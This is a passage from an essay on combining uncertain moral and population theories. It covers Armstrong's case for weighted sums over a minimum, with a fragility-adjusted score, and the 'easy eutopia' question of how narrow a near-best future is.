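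### Putting fragility into the theories

Armstrong's 2021 post moves away from using a minimum to combine theories. He divides the things people may value into three groups. Some are valuable in rough proportion to their amount. Some are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, so that losing them makes the rest worthless. Others, such as suffering, could be disastrous at extreme levels. Write v for the valuable variables and s for the dangerous ones, which get worse as they fall below 0. Let N be 1 if every necessary variable is at or above 0, and 0 otherwise. Then:

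Score = N × (v₁ + v₂ + …) − (e^(−s₁) + e^(−s₂) + …)

The AI doesn't know which candidates belong in each group, so it averages this score over the possibilities. If 10 of 100 candidates are necessary, letting one of them fall below 0 loses about 10% of the first part of the expected score.

If we take the minimum over the possibilities, the same event counts as losing that entire part, even if only one of a trillion trillion candidates is really necessary. If one candidate is already below 0, an AI that maximises the minimum will give up any amount of ordinary value for a tiny chance of repairing it.

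Armstrong concludes that any good reason for using a minimum, smooth or not, is also information about what we value. We can add that information to the theories and then use a weighted sum, which lets us compare the danger with what we would give up to avoid it. He describes the argument as not fully proven, and accepts that a minimum might still be safer in practice if people are bad at writing down trade-offs. A reader added that worst-case reasoning is also appropriate when an opponent, such as someone laying landmines, chooses which variables matter, though the population case has no such opponent.

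His argument weakens the support that fragility gives to fuzzier procedures. Suppose the person thinks a world is worthless if its average welfare is below 5, however many people it contains. If we add that condition to the total view, Z scores 0, Y scores highest, and even rounding selects Y.

But the person endorsed the plain total view in those 45 runs. The dislike of worlds like Z may appear only in the other 55 answers, and somebody has to decide to add it to the total view as a condition. A smooth minimum protects against such omissions without anyone having to identify them, so there is a practical reason to use it when we expect the theories to be incomplete.

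### How narrow the target is

Fragility matters less if many different futures would be almost as good as the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, call this the easy eutopia view, on which society could reach a near-best future without aiming at a very specific idea of one. Society could still reach a narrow target by deliberately working towards it. The wider series, *Better Futures*, considers value as a product of several factors, which would make the target narrow. If five factors each reach 80% of their best level, their average is 80% of its best level, but their product is about 33%.

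The three population theories differ in how much of the available resources a near-best future needs. With g at 0.99 and everyone at the same welfare, 500 people achieve more than 99% of the highest compromise score that any number of people could reach at that welfare level. On the total view, they achieve 0.05% of what a million people would. On the average view, the number of people makes no difference.

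A future with abundant resources could therefore come close to the best outcome on the average and compromise theories and still add people to increase total welfare, provided their lives were as good as everyone else's. A fuzzy procedure would then sacrifice little value on the total view. Among W, X, Y and Z, however, larger populations always have much lower welfare per person, so protecting value on one theory sacrifices a great deal on another.
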